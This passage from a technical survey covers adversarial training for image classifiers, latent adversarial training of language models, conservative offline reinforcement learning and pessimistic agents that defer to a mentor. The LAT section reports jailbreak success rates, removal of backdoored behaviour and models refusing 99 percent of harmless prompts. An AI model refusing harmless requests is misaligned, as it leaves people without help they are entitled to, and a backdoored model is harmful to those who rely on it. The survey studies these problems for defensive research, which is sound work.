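A further control supports this. The team removed from each image everything that overlapped with the patterns, so the network no longer had to combine the two. Curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse at any of the combinations of pattern strength and perturbation limit they had tried before. This is the best causal evidence on the subject, because the team turned the collapse on and off by changing only the data. However, the patterns are artificial and predict the label perfectly. The evidence linking these results to ordinary photographs is mainly a similar rise in curvature and a filtering experiment. Removing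 fine detail from CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy after single-step training from 0 to 47.0 percent at a limit of 8/255, but accuracy stayed at zero at 16/255.

In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined the collapse layer by layer. In a network trained with a limit of 16/255, the early layers became unstable first and most severely. Some of their weights also came to dominate. The largest singular values, which measure how strongly a layer can stretch its input, nearly tripled. The researchers attribute the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that run through these weights.

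Deleting the largest 10 percent of weights in the first five layers cut accuracy against single-step attacks by 22 points, while deleting small weights had almost no effect. Deleting large weights from later layers had a smaller effect. Accuracy against multi-step attacks recovered only to 2.65 percent. These results are good evidence that the shortcut depends mainly on large weights in the early layers, but they also suggest that a collapsed network has little robustness without it.

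### Where the explanations differ

All three studies conclude that the network has learned a shortcut that works against the training attack and little else. Their evidence is also consistent. The channel that He and colleagues deleted is in the first layer, and Lin and colleagues found the greatest damage in the early layers. The dominant channels respond to fine, high-frequency detail, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that perturbations shift towards such detail after the collapse.

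Ortiz-Jimenez et al. call those perturbations meaningless, because they no longer line up with the patterns the network uses to classify images. But He et al. argue that the perturbations carry the label, and their random-label result is hard to explain otherwise. Both could be right, since a perturbation can be noise with respect to the image's real features and still encode the label for one particular network. Running the random-label test on the images with planted patterns would help to settle this.

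The collapse comes from combining dependence on the current network with a weak, predictable search for perturbations, so training against the current network isn't in itself a mistake. A ten-step attack also depends on the current network, but training with it didn't collapse at any of the four perturbation limits that Lin and colleagues tried. Extra steps don't always prevent collapse, though. With a limit of 16/255, He and colleagues also produced collapses in multi-step training when each step was 12/255 or longer, and adding more steps of that length didn't help. Using perturbations that didn't depend on the network would remove this dependence, but He and colleagues argue that it would protect only against attackers who can't see inside the network.

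### Remedies and their cost

Most remedies either add noise before the attack or penalize the sharp curvature that makes the attack fail. N-FGSM adds more random noise than usual to each image before the single attack step. GradAlign keeps the loss nearly linear by penalizing differences between the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. Lin and colleagues' method, LAP, perturbs the network's weights during training, most strongly in the early layers, to keep a stable shortcut from forming. It computes the weight and image perturbations together, so it adds only about 7 percent to training time.

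Lin and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a battery of four attacks that includes one that uses no gradients:

| Training method | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 | Limit 32/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, no noise | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0 |
| Single step, random start | 42.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0 |
| N-FGSM | 44.2% | 18.6% | 0.0% | 11.0 |
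| N-FGSM with LAP | 45.0% | 19.6% | 8.9% | 11.8 |
| GradAlign | 44.8% | 19.1% | 6.7% | 36.1 |
| Two-step attack | 42.9% | 17.9% | 3.8% | 16.4 |
| Ten-step attack | 46.4% | 22.0% | 10.9% | 59.1 |

At 8/255, a random start prevents the collapse without extra computation. At 16/255, stronger noise is enough, and LAP adds about one point. Ten-step training is still the most robust, but it takes five times as long. At 32/255, only ten-step training beats the 10 percent that a classifier would score by always giving the same answer, so the other methods that avoid a collapse there provide no useful robustness.

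Starting the attack from a better point doesn't always prevent collapse. He et al. started each single-step attack from the result of a seven-step search, and the network still eventually collapsed at a perturbation limit of 16/255.

A standard multi-step attack can also miss a collapse. On a larger set of photographs with planted patterns, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found networks that resisted such an attack but failed under AutoAttack. The curvature that had made the training attack fail also made the stronger multi-step attack fail.

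### A radius measured in the model's own units

A network can't change how large a step of 8/255 is relative to the range of pixel values, but it can change the relative size of a step when the attack perturbs values that the network computes itself. Attacks on text often do this because words don't allow arbitrarily small changes.

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow perturbed word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model. They proposed this only to reduce overfitting, since a perturbed embedding matches no real word and an attacker can't normally access it. A model could learn very large embeddings, which would make a perturbation of fixed length insignificant, so they rescaled the embeddings to a standard mean and variance. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017)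 describes the same problem and also normalizes its embeddings.

*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) goes deeper and perturbs activations, the vectors that a model passes from one layer to the next. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the objective as:

```
minimize over θ:  average of  [  loss( f(x), y )
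                   + λ · max over H' within ε of H(x, θ) of  loss( f(x; H'), y )  ]
```

H(x, θ) holds the activations for input x at a chosen layer, and f(x; H') is the model's output when H' replaces them. The weight λ sets how much the perturbed case counts. The label y still comes from outside the model, but the current model determines the centre of the ball and the units of its radius, so the ball is a model-dependent set even when ε is fixed.

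Suppose one layer produces activations h and the next multiplies them by a matrix B. Now make h ten times larger and B ten times smaller:

```
before:   B · (h + r)            =  B·h + B·r
after:    (B/10) · (10·h + r)    =  B·h + B·r/10
```

The model's output for each prompt is unchanged, but a perturbation r of the same length has a tenth of its former effect. The latent loss therefore falls, even though the model is just as easy to fool with a prompt as before.

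The usual design of language models allows this. Each block of layers adds its output to a running sum, the *residual stream*, and later blocks normalize that sum before using it. If everything added to the stream grew tenfold, normalization would cancel the growth. A KL penalty on harmless prompts, a common safeguard, wouldn't prevent the growth, because it compares only outputs. Two common practices probably do limit it: training for only a short time, and training only a small low-rank adapter, which can't enlarge all of a model's weights uniformly.

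Theory supports the concern for embeddings. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, derive an upper bound on the error under attack of a simplified transformer after embedding-space training. The part of the bound that depends on the radius is proportional to

```
( sum of σᵢ⁴ ) / ( σ_min⁴ + ε⁴ )
```

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix and σ_min is the smallest. If they all equal 1, a radius of 2 makes this term 17 times smaller than a radius of 0 would. If they all equal 10, the same radius shrinks it by less than 1 percent.

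No study appears to have measured whether language models inflate their activations during LAT, although I could easily have missed such a check in a longer paper. Researchers reuse the same radius across models whose activations may differ in size. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies a radius of 2.0 to three models from different developers. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, tuned a radius of 6 on one model and kept it for two others.

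Merzouk and colleagues also varied the radius on the first model and found clearly diminishing returns beyond 1. This is somewhat reassuring, because at a radius of 6, activations could grow severalfold before the perturbation became too weak to be useful. But the result covers only one model and one training set, and the team didn't report how the activations changed.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) sets the perturbation radius to 25 percent of the average feature size, measured once before adversarial training. Training then updates only a small classifier that takes these features as input, so the classifier can't rescale them. In full LAT, training changes the activations, so a radius set once would no longer match their size. One could test for rescaling directly by recording the size of the activations throughout training and comparing the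 results with a second run in which the radius stays a constant fraction of that size.

### Robustness and side effects in language models

Rescaling can't account for all of LAT's benefits, because researchers also test the trained models with real prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a targeted version. The adversary looks for activations that make a specific harmful answer more likely, and the model trains to refuse despite them. The adversary perturbs activations at four layers, with a separate limit for each.

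On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate over six kinds of attack was 19.6 percent for the original model and 6.0 percent after ordinary refusal training. Adding perturbations to both the embeddings and the deeper activations lowered it to 1.8 percent. Because both were added together, this result doesn't show how much the deeper perturbations contributed. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent, and the model still answered 99.8 percent of a set of harmless requests.

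The team also tried to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave harmfully. Preference training alone did little in most of the five backdoored models, but adding LAT largely removed the behaviour in all five, without knowledge of the trigger. Results for unlearning dangerous knowledge were weaker. Retraining on two examples recovered an average of 74.7 percent of the lost performance in models unlearned without LAT, and 59.9 percent in those unlearned with it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the method is hard to tune, and that the data, the layers and the radius all matter. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

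Later studies found larger side effects. Fu and Wang applied embedding-space training with one radius, 0.05, to six models and measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of a fixed reference model. All six got worse. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 91.1 to 77.1 percent, and Mistral-7B from 91.0 to 15.8 percent. The damage might be uneven because the same radius is large for some models and small for others, but the models differ in many other ways.

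Fu and Wang's improved method penalizes the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values. It raised Vicuna-7B's score from 36.7 to 65.1 percent and slightly weakened its defences, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 45.7 to 29.7 percent. It also cut the weight of the adversarial loss to a fifth, so the penalty may not be what helped Vicuna. Varying the penalty's strength made little consistent difference.

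In the most worrying result, Merzouk and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B refused 99 percent of 1,000 harmless but toxic-sounding prompts after standard LAT, up from 53 percent before. After their own variant of LAT, it refused 66 percent. The variant trains the model to disagree with 66 statements such as "I insult people" while perturbations push it to agree. Standard LAT was a competitor to theirs, and they don't report how the model does on these prompts after refusal training without perturbations. The excess refusals could therefore come from the refusal examples instead of the latent attack. The prompts were also chosen to provoke needless refusals, which may explain much of the contrast with the 99.8 percent compliance that Sheshadri and colleagues measured.

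In another experiment, the team shuffled or reversed the desired answers to the statements. Harmful compliance still fell eventually, but the model's general abilities collapsed with it. A low attack success rate can therefore result from a model that no longer works properly.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that LAT concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in two main directions of one 7-billion-parameter model's activations. The model was somewhat more resistant to interference designed using other models, but less resistant to interference designed using its own activations.

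Here too, researchers are trying to reduce the computation needed to search for attacks. According to He, Lin and colleagues, an eight-step latent attack accounts for about two-thirds of the computation in LAT. They compute the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, then apply it to the full model. Combined with training fewer parameters, this saves an average of 29.6 percent of the computation per step, with a moderate loss of robustness. Experience with images suggests that models trained this way should be tested against attacks much stronger than the one used in training.

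## Conservative Q-learning and its corrections, 2020 to 2026

Adversarial training of image classifiers can rely on true labels because people can name what is in a picture. A log of past decisions doesn't record what would have happened under other decisions. For example, a hospital's charts show how patients fared only on the doses they received. A learner has only its own estimates for other doses, so any method that guards against errors in those estimates has to start from the estimates themselves.

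*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from such a log without trying anything new. Each record holds a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. The *behaviour policy* is the rule, often unknown, that produced the logged actions. Many methods estimate *Q-values*, where Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A discount factor γ, such as 0.99, shrinks rewards a little for every step they lie in the future. Q-learning moves each estimate towards a target:

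```
target = r + γ · max over a' of Q(s', a')
```

Here r is the logged reward and s' is the next state. The second term comes from the model's own earlier estimates, which training treats as constants (stop-gradient).

The overestimation comes from taking the maximum over estimated values. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5, and the model's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will average about 8.1, because it belongs to the action the model overrates most. An agent that could act would try that action, receive 5 and correct its estimate, but an offline learner can't, so it uses the 8.1 in its next target. If the same error occurs at every later step and γ is 0.9, the estimates end up about 28 points too high.

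Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a shop with 20 periods to sell 30 perishable items, and trained pricing policies on 500 logged episodes. Q-learning without a safeguard earned 24.7 percent of the best possible return, while conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, earned 92.6 percent. Imitating the logged prices did better still, earning 96.8 percent, because those prices were already close to optimal.

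### An adversary that looks for high estimates

CQL adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

```
minimize over Q:
    α · [ average Q(s, a) for actions drawn from μ
          − average Q(s, a) for logged actions ]
    + ½ · average of ( Q(s, a) − target )²
```

The adversary is μ, a probability distribution over actions in each state. It gives more probability to actions with high current Q-values, and training then lowers those values. The second average raises the values of logged actions to compensate, and α sets the strength of the whole penalty.

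Left alone, the adversary would put all its probability on the single highest estimate. Kumar and colleagues therefore give it a bonus for entropy, written H(μ), which is larger the more evenly μ spreads its probability. For any μ,

```
average of Q under μ  +  H(μ)  =  log Σ exp Q(s, a)  −  KL( μ ‖ softmax(Q) )
```

where the softmax gives each action a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). The divergence is zero only when μ equals the softmax, so that is the adversary's best choice, and the value it attains is the log-sum-exp term, a smooth version of the maximum. For a logged action a, the penalty is then

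```
log Σ exp Q(s, ·)  −  Q(s, a)   =   − log softmax(a)
```

This is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that predicts the logged action, using the Q-values as its scores. CQL therefore combines ordinary Q-learning with imitation of the logged actions.

Suppose the log contains action A, whose estimate is 2, while the untried actions B and C have estimates of 3 and 1. The softmax gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The log-sum-exp is 3.41, and subtracting A's estimate gives a penalty of 1.41, which equals the negative log of A's probability. One gradient step of size 1 on this penalty raises A to 2.76 and lowers B to 2.33 and C to 0.91. A now has the highest estimate, and the penalty has fallen to 0.60.

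B loses the most because its estimate was the highest, whether or not that estimate was right. If B is worth 3, the penalty has made the model wrong about the best action. In a table with a separate entry for each action, an action that never appears in the log has no squared-error term either, so its estimate would keep falling, but more and more slowly. In a neural network, the parameters it shares with logged actions limit the fall.

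The penalty also depends on the units of reward. If the designers counted rewards in cents instead of tenths of a dollar, the three estimates would be 20, 30 and 10, and the penalty would be 10.0 instead of 1.41. Adding the same amount to all three estimates would not change the penalty, which depends only on the differences between them, so the squared-error term has to keep their overall level right.

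### What the lower-bound theorems guarantee

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL's estimates lie below the true values, but the theorem depends on the version. In a table without sampling error, the penalty without its logged-action term lowers each estimate by α · μ(a)/b(a) at every update, where b(a) is the action's share of the log. With that term, the reduction is α · (μ(a)/b(a) − 1), which is negative for actions that μ chooses less often than the log does. The table works this out for α = 1 and a policy that μ matches exactly:

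| Action | Share of the log | Policy's share | Change without the logged-action term | Change with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | −0.33 | +0.67 |
| B | 30% | 30% | −1.00 | 0 |
| C | 10% | 50% | −5.00 | −4.00 |
| Average under the policy | | | −2.87 | −1.87 |

The first version gives a pointwise bound, which holds for every action in every logged state. The second, which people normally mean by CQL, guarantees only that the average estimate under the policy is too low. Its estimate for an individual action can be too high, as it is for A, the action with the most records. Kumar and colleagues gave up the pointwise bound because the bound on the average is tighter and policy training uses the average.

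Both results hold with high probability, provided α is large enough to outweigh sampling error. For the second version, the required α grows without limit as the policy approaches the behaviour policy, because the average penalty shrinks to zero while the sampling error remains. The derivation also assumes that every action was logged at least once in each logged state, so it covers rare actions better than untried ones.

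Another theorem covers the full algorithm, in which the policy changes while the Q-values train. It requires the policy to stay close to the softmax of the current Q-values. In practice this means updating the policy slowly, so Kumar and colleagues set its learning rate to a tenth of the usual one. They extended the theory to linear models and one idealized kind of neural network, but left a rigorous treatment of deep networks to later work.

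Later papers don't always distinguish these versions. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026), a paper on a more recent method, states that CQL's estimate is below the true value for each action the data cover. Action A in the table is a counterexample. Rawat correctly describes the theorem as a bound on the policy's average.

The bound on the average held when Kumar and colleagues tested it on three datasets from a simulated one-legged robot. CQL underestimated the policy's return by 43, 11 and 7 points. The pointwise version underestimated it by 151, 23 and 157, so the extra guarantee made the estimates less accurate.

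### Caution that follows proportions instead of counts

The average reduction of 1.87 in the table equals the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the log. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also points out this equality and notes that the reduction is zero only when the policy and the log are identical. The caution therefore grows as the policy departs from the log.

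But the divergence depends only on proportions. An action with 2 of 20 records gets the same penalty as one with 2,000 of 20,000, although the second's sampling error is about 32 times smaller. CQL with a fixed α therefore fails the shrinkage part of the test for calibrated humility.

A count-based penalty does better on this point. Rawat describes an algorithm by Jin, Yang and Wang that subtracts an amount proportional to one over the square root of the number of visits to each state and action. Quadrupling the number of records halves the penalty, in line with the sampling error. The guarantee depends only on how well the log covers the states and actions that the best policy would visit. But the method requires states that recur. A robot's camera almost never records the same image twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one.

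CQL's reductions also compound, because each target contains estimates that the penalty has already lowered. If the average reduction is 1.87 at every state and γ is 0.99, the total underestimate is 187. Discounting keeps the total finite in the tabular case, but the estimate can still be far below any return the policy could achieve.

The chi-squared formula may explain why adding poor data can hurt CQL. For a policy that always takes one action, the average reduction is α · (1/b − 1), where b is that action's share of the log. If adding random records lowers the share of an expert's action from 50 to 10 percent, the reduction rises from α to 9α, even though every expert record remains. *Reducing Conservativeness* tested such mixtures on two simulated robots and found that CQL's scores fell as the share of random data grew.

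That decline was from a strong start. CQL's rivals did even worse on a mixture of random and expert data for the one-legged robot, where CQL scored 110.5 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, and the best alternative that Kumar and colleagues tested scored 11.1. On purely expert data, imitation did about as well as CQL.

### A floor under the estimates

Excessive caution does its most visible damage when an agent trained offline starts to act and continues learning. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) observed that an agent trained with CQL often loses much of its skill at this point and needs many trials to recover it. Suppose the offline policy is worth 80 but CQL values it at 10. The agent tries a mediocre action worth 30, learns its value correctly, and then prefers it to the offline policy's better actions. In their experiments, performance recovered as the Q-values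 rose to a realistic range.

Nakamoto and colleagues divide the total loss during this phase, the *regret*, into two parts:

```
regret = sum of ( best possible value − highest estimated value )
       + sum of ( highest estimated value − policy's true value )
```

Pessimism keeps the second part small by preventing overestimates. It also lowers the highest estimate, which makes the first part larger, so beyond some point more pessimism no longer improves safety.

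Their remedy, Cal-QL, changes one term of the CQL penalty. In place of the average of Q(s, a) under the policy, it uses the average of

```
max( Q(s, a),  V_ref(s) )
```

where V_ref(s) is the value of a reference policy, in practice the behaviour policy. While Q is above the reference value, the penalty pushes it down as before. Once Q falls below, the maximum is a constant and the push stops. In the example above, if the behaviour policy was worth 60, the penalty would stop lowering the estimate at about 60 and the action worth 30 would no longer tempt the agent.

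The team estimates V_ref by adding up the rewards that followed each logged state. Because the floor comes from observed outcomes, it doesn't change as the model trains, unlike the target in Q-learning. On kitchen tasks for a robot arm, replacing these sums with a separate network's predictions hardly changed performance.

They pre-trained on logs for 11 tasks and then let the agents practise. Scores out of 100, before and after practice, were:

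| Task | CQL | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 55 → 13 | 79 → 99 |
| Kitchen tasks, mixed data | 56 → 50 | 38 → 80 |
| Medium-sized maze | 62 → 98 | 54 → 97 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 42 → 71 | 44 → 90 |

Average regret, on a scale where 1 is the worst, was 0.41 for CQL and 0.22 for Cal-QL. Removing the conservative penalty altogether once the agents could collect new data was worse than either method, and the average score fell from 42 to 29. So the agents still needed some caution at that stage.

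The maze result shows that the floor doesn't always matter. In a follow-up, Nakamoto and colleagues compared a varied maze dataset with a narrow one, in which a scripted controller always walked from the same start to the same goal. With varied data, CQL and Cal-QL behaved alike, and the floor almost never took effect. With narrow data, CQL's estimates were much lower, and its performance dropped when practice began and didn't recover, while Cal-QL avoided the drop.

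On narrow data, CQL's estimates fell below even the returns that the log recorded for the behaviour policy, so the gaps in the data can't justify all of its extra caution. Nakamoto and colleagues call an estimate "calibrated" when it is at least the reference policy's value, a much weaker condition than statistical calibration. Cal-QL uses that value as a floor, which removes the caution that the logged returns contradict. Above the floor it penalizes actions exactly as CQL does, so it does not otherwise match caution to error.

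### Pessimism about an advantage

The behaviour policy can also serve as the standard of comparison from the outset. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this *relative pessimism*. It sets up a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads. The follower is a *critic*, a function f(s, a) that estimates values, and it chooses f to minimize

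```
average of [ f(s, policy's action) − f(s, logged action) ]
    + β · inconsistency of f with the logged rewards and transitions
```

The first part is the policy's apparent advantage over the log, which training maximizes under the worst-case critic. Copying the behaviour policy gives an advantage of zero under every critic, so a policy that maximizes its worst-case advantage achieves at least zero for any β. Its real performance is then no worse than the log's if the critics considered include the true value function and sampling errors are negligible.

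Because only differences between values count, a critic can't make the policy look bad by lowering all values together, which is how CQL's estimates lose their scale. An unfavourable critic that conflicts with the data incurs a penalty weighted by β. This penalty is larger where many records establish an action's consequences than where records are scarce. The resulting caution tracks the uncertainty left by the data more closely than CQL's does, although a designer must still choose β, and a class of critics that is too narrow could exclude the correct one.

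### Distance from the logged actions

Neural networks often estimate well between their training points but poorly far outside them. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (SCQ; Shimizu, Levine and colleagues, 2024) therefore penalizes an action only if it lies further than a threshold from the nearest logged action in the same state. If a robot's log contains motor settings of 0.4 and 0.6, CQL may penalize 0.5 whenever the policy favours it, whereas SCQ would penalize 3.0 but not 0.5.

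Searching the whole log for the nearest action would be slow, so Shimizu and colleagues train a second network to reconstruct logged actions and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign that an action is far from the log. The threshold is the average error over the log. Unless all the errors are equal, some logged actions must have above-average errors, so the method will treat them as unfamiliar. They acknowledge that the second network can misclassify actions in this way.

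SCQ's theory restores a pointwise bound, but a weaker one than the paper's summary suggests. In a linear model of the environment, with a suitable penalty strength, every estimate is at most ε above the true value. The proof assumes that errors near logged actions, where SCQ applies no caution, are already no larger than ε, but the network's accuracy there is what one would want to check. A second theorem shows that SCQ's average estimate can lie between CQL's and the true value.

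Across 15 datasets from simulated walking robots, SCQ averaged 80.3 and CQL 70.4. Without the penalty, SCQ's score on one dataset fell from 98.8 to 13.4, so the remaining caution clearly helped there.

SCQ's lead was larger on maze tasks, at 79.2 against 50.6, but those results are weaker evidence for the distance rule because Shimizu and colleagues also added a term for the mazes that keeps the policy close to logged actions. On the two largest mazes, SCQ scored 67.2 and 60.0 with its penalty and 61.6 and 62.6 without it, while CQL scored about 15. Most of the gain on those mazes must have come from something other than selective pessimism, probably the added term.

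Unlike a high value estimate, distance from the logged actions is at least a plausible sign of error. SCQ guards against extrapolation error but doesn't account for sparse or noisy data near those actions. A single logged action nearby removes the penalty, even if its reward was a fluke. SCQ also needs retuning for each environment.

### State-by-state caution in UNIQ

Upadhyay's method, UNIQ, estimates uncertainty directly and adjusts how conservative it is in each state. It builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates unlogged actions. IQL learns a state's value as an *expectile* of the Q-values of logged actions, a kind of average that weights high and low values differently. If half the logged actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, the expectile at level τ is 10τ. A level of 0.5 gives the ordinary average, 5, and a level of 0.9 gives 9, close to the value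 of the best logged action.

IQL uses one level everywhere. UNIQ lowers it where several value estimates disagree:

```
u(s) = σ(s) / q

τ(s) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) · sigmoid( −k · ( u(s) − 1 ) )
```

Here σ(s) is the standard deviation of the estimates for state s, q is a threshold from held-out data, and k sets how sharply the level responds to disagreement. If τ can range from 0.5 to 0.9 and k is 4, low disagreement (u = 0.5) in the state above gives a value of 8.5, and high disagreement (u = 2) gives 5.1. UNIQ also subtracts κ · σ from the values in its Q-learning targets.

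The threshold q comes from *conformal calibration*. UNIQ sets aside a fifth of the log, measures an error on each of those records, and chooses q so that, for example, 90 percent of the errors fall below it. A new record from the same source will then have an error below q with a probability of at least 90 percent. This guarantee applies to errors on records, whereas UNIQ compares q with the disagreement between estimates. Upadhyay argues that errors and disagreement rise and fall together, but acknowledges that q is a global rescaling with no guarantee for individual states. Doubling q halves u everywhere, so σ alone determines which states get more caution than others.

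The error is also a doubtful measure of accuracy, because it largely compares one estimate with another. It is the gap between a state's estimated value and the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. Suppose every reward in an environment is zero and a model values every state at 50. With γ at 0.99, the error is |0 + 49.5 − 50| = 0.5, although the model is wrong by 50. Virtual adversarial training also checks a model's predictions against each other, so agreement between neighbouring predictions can hide a shared mistake.

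UNIQ recomputes q as the estimates train, which wrongly makes it least cautious early on, when the estimates fit worst. The poor fit makes q large, so u is small and τ stays near its most optimistic level. Upadhyay reports that q settles after about 300,000 training steps and that performance on one dataset stayed low until about 700,000 steps.

On nine robot datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 78.3 for CQL. But Upadhyay chose κ separately for each task, and on one dataset the score dropped from 58.1 with κ at 0 to 13.7 with κ at 1. If the method's caution tracked error accurately, it shouldn't need a different κ for each task.

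A set of single-run comparisons on four of the datasets makes the source of the gain harder still to identify:

| Version of UNIQ | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method, three estimates per level | 59.4 |
| Same τ in every state | 49.1 |
| No conformal rescaling | 45.2 |
| One estimate per level | 59.1 |
| Five estimates per level | 47.2 |

The second and third rows seem to support the design, but the fourth row doesn't. It uses a single estimate, which leaves no disagreement to measure, so σ is zero and τ is the same in every state, yet the score is practically unchanged. These scores are also far below the main results. On one dataset, the full method scored 59.3 here and 101.6 in the main results. UNIQ targets calibrated humility more directly than any of the other corrections to CQL and IQL, but its results don't yet show that it achieves this.

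### Why ensemble members need independent targets

UNIQ's estimates form an *ensemble*, a group of models that learn the same quantity from different starting points. The models' disagreement indicates error only if their mistakes are at least partly independent. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue that this independence matters especially in offline reinforcement learning, where the training targets come from estimates.

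Suppose two ensemble members value a poorly known state at 2 and 10. An action leads there with no immediate reward, and γ is 0.9. If each member computes its own target, they learn values of 1.8 and 9 for the action, so they still disagree. If both train on the average, each learns 5.4, and the action looks well understood. If both train on the lower value, each learns a cautious 1.8, but the disagreement still disappears, so any rule that uses it to measure uncertainty will miss the uncertainty about this action.

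UNIQ's ensemble members all fit the output of one Q-network, so they can differ only in how they fit these shared targets. If the network is wrong about a state, the members will tend to make the same error.

Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove the errors they share. A common rule takes the lowest estimate in the ensemble. With ten independent estimates, the lowest averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and with fifty, 2.25. But if the members' errors have a correlation of 0.96, the independent part of each error has a standard deviation only a fifth as large as the total. Taking the lowest of ten then subtracts an average of just 0.31 standard deviations, while the shared error is typically about three times as large.

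Kumar and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. On one of the three robot datasets where CQL's estimates were slightly too low, the lowest estimate from two Q-networks exceeded the policy's return by 26 trillion, and the lowest from twenty still exceeded it by 885,000. Errors common to all the networks would produce this pattern, but the comparison doesn't isolate shared targets as the cause.

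EDAC, a 2021 method by An and colleagues, trains a large ensemble with an extra term that makes its members respond differently to changes in the action. It had the highest average in Upadhyay's comparison, 92.9, but needs an estimated 2,500 megabytes of graphics memory, compared with 250 for UNIQ. UNIQ uses less memory because its ensemble members share most of their parameters, but this sharing is another reason they may make the same mistakes.

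## Agents that plan for the worst hypothesis they still believe, 2020 to 2026

Disagreement within an ensemble is a rough substitute for a full set of beliefs, in which every hypothesis has a probability that Bayes' rule updates after each observation. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses such beliefs. It would need far too much computation to run in a complicated environment, but the mathematics shows what this kind of caution could achieve in the ideal case.

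The agent's hypotheses are *world-models*, which predict the next observation and reward from the whole history so far. Each has a *prior* weight before any evidence and a *posterior* weight after it. The agent takes world-models from the top of the ranking until their posterior weights add up to more than β, and then chooses

```
the policy π that maximizes   the minimum over ν in the top set of   V(π, ν)
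```

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of π if ν is true.

Suppose four world-models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. A familiar route is worth 0.5 under all of them, while a shortcut is worth 0.9 under the first two and 0.1 under the third. When β is 0.95, the set contains the first three models. The shortcut averages 0.83 over them, but its worst case is 0.1, so the agent takes the familiar route. When β is 0.85, the third model drops out and the agent takes the shortcut.

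With β at 0.95, the agent may avoid the shortcut forever. If all the models predict the same observations on the familiar route, the third model's weight never falls.

### Why unprecedented events look fatal

Cohen and Hutter use this reluctance to prove a safety theorem. For any event that has never happened, if the agent's class of world-models is rich enough, it includes a "fatal" model that matches the true world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can separate them and the ratio of their weights stays constant.

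If β is close enough to 1, the fatal model stays in the set, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another plan or, if every plan is worth zero, lets a mentor choose the action. The theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime:

```
P( the agent never causes the event first )  ≥  1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)
```

Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and c is the fatal model's weight as a fraction of the true one's.

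The theorem's main attraction is that designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it. But the argument doesn't depend on the event being bad, so the agent avoids unprecedented good events just as firmly. The agent is cautious about whatever is new, and novelty is only a rough guide to where its beliefs are wrong.

The required pessimism can also be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a β of 0.95 gives a lower bound of −4,999, which guarantees nothing. A 99 percent guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999.

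### Deferring to a mentor

A mentor can supply the evidence that the agent won't collect. If the mentor causes the event and rewards continue, this refutes the model that predicted the event would be fatal, and that model's weight drops to zero.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their posterior weights. It calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world, and defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They give no rate for either result.

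The agent can also do better than its mentor. In a toy case, the mentor flips a fair coin, earning 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Following the mentor is therefore worth 0.75 at every step, and the value of the agent's policy must approach at least 0.75 from every step, including those where it picks tails. Strict alternation starting with tails is worth only 0.74 with a discount factor of 0.9, because the smaller reward comes first. The agent must therefore pick heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β. It is only an informal conjecture that a pessimistic agent would outperform people at realistic tasks, based on how often people miss patterns that their own evidence strongly supports.

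*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out a gap in performance guarantees of this type. The guarantees compare the agent with a mentor who starts from whatever situation the agent has already reached, so an agent that has wrecked its only car can still meet them by doing as well as the mentor would with the same wrecked car. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem covers some of this gap, but only when β is close enough to 1.

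### An imitator that asks with its leftover probability

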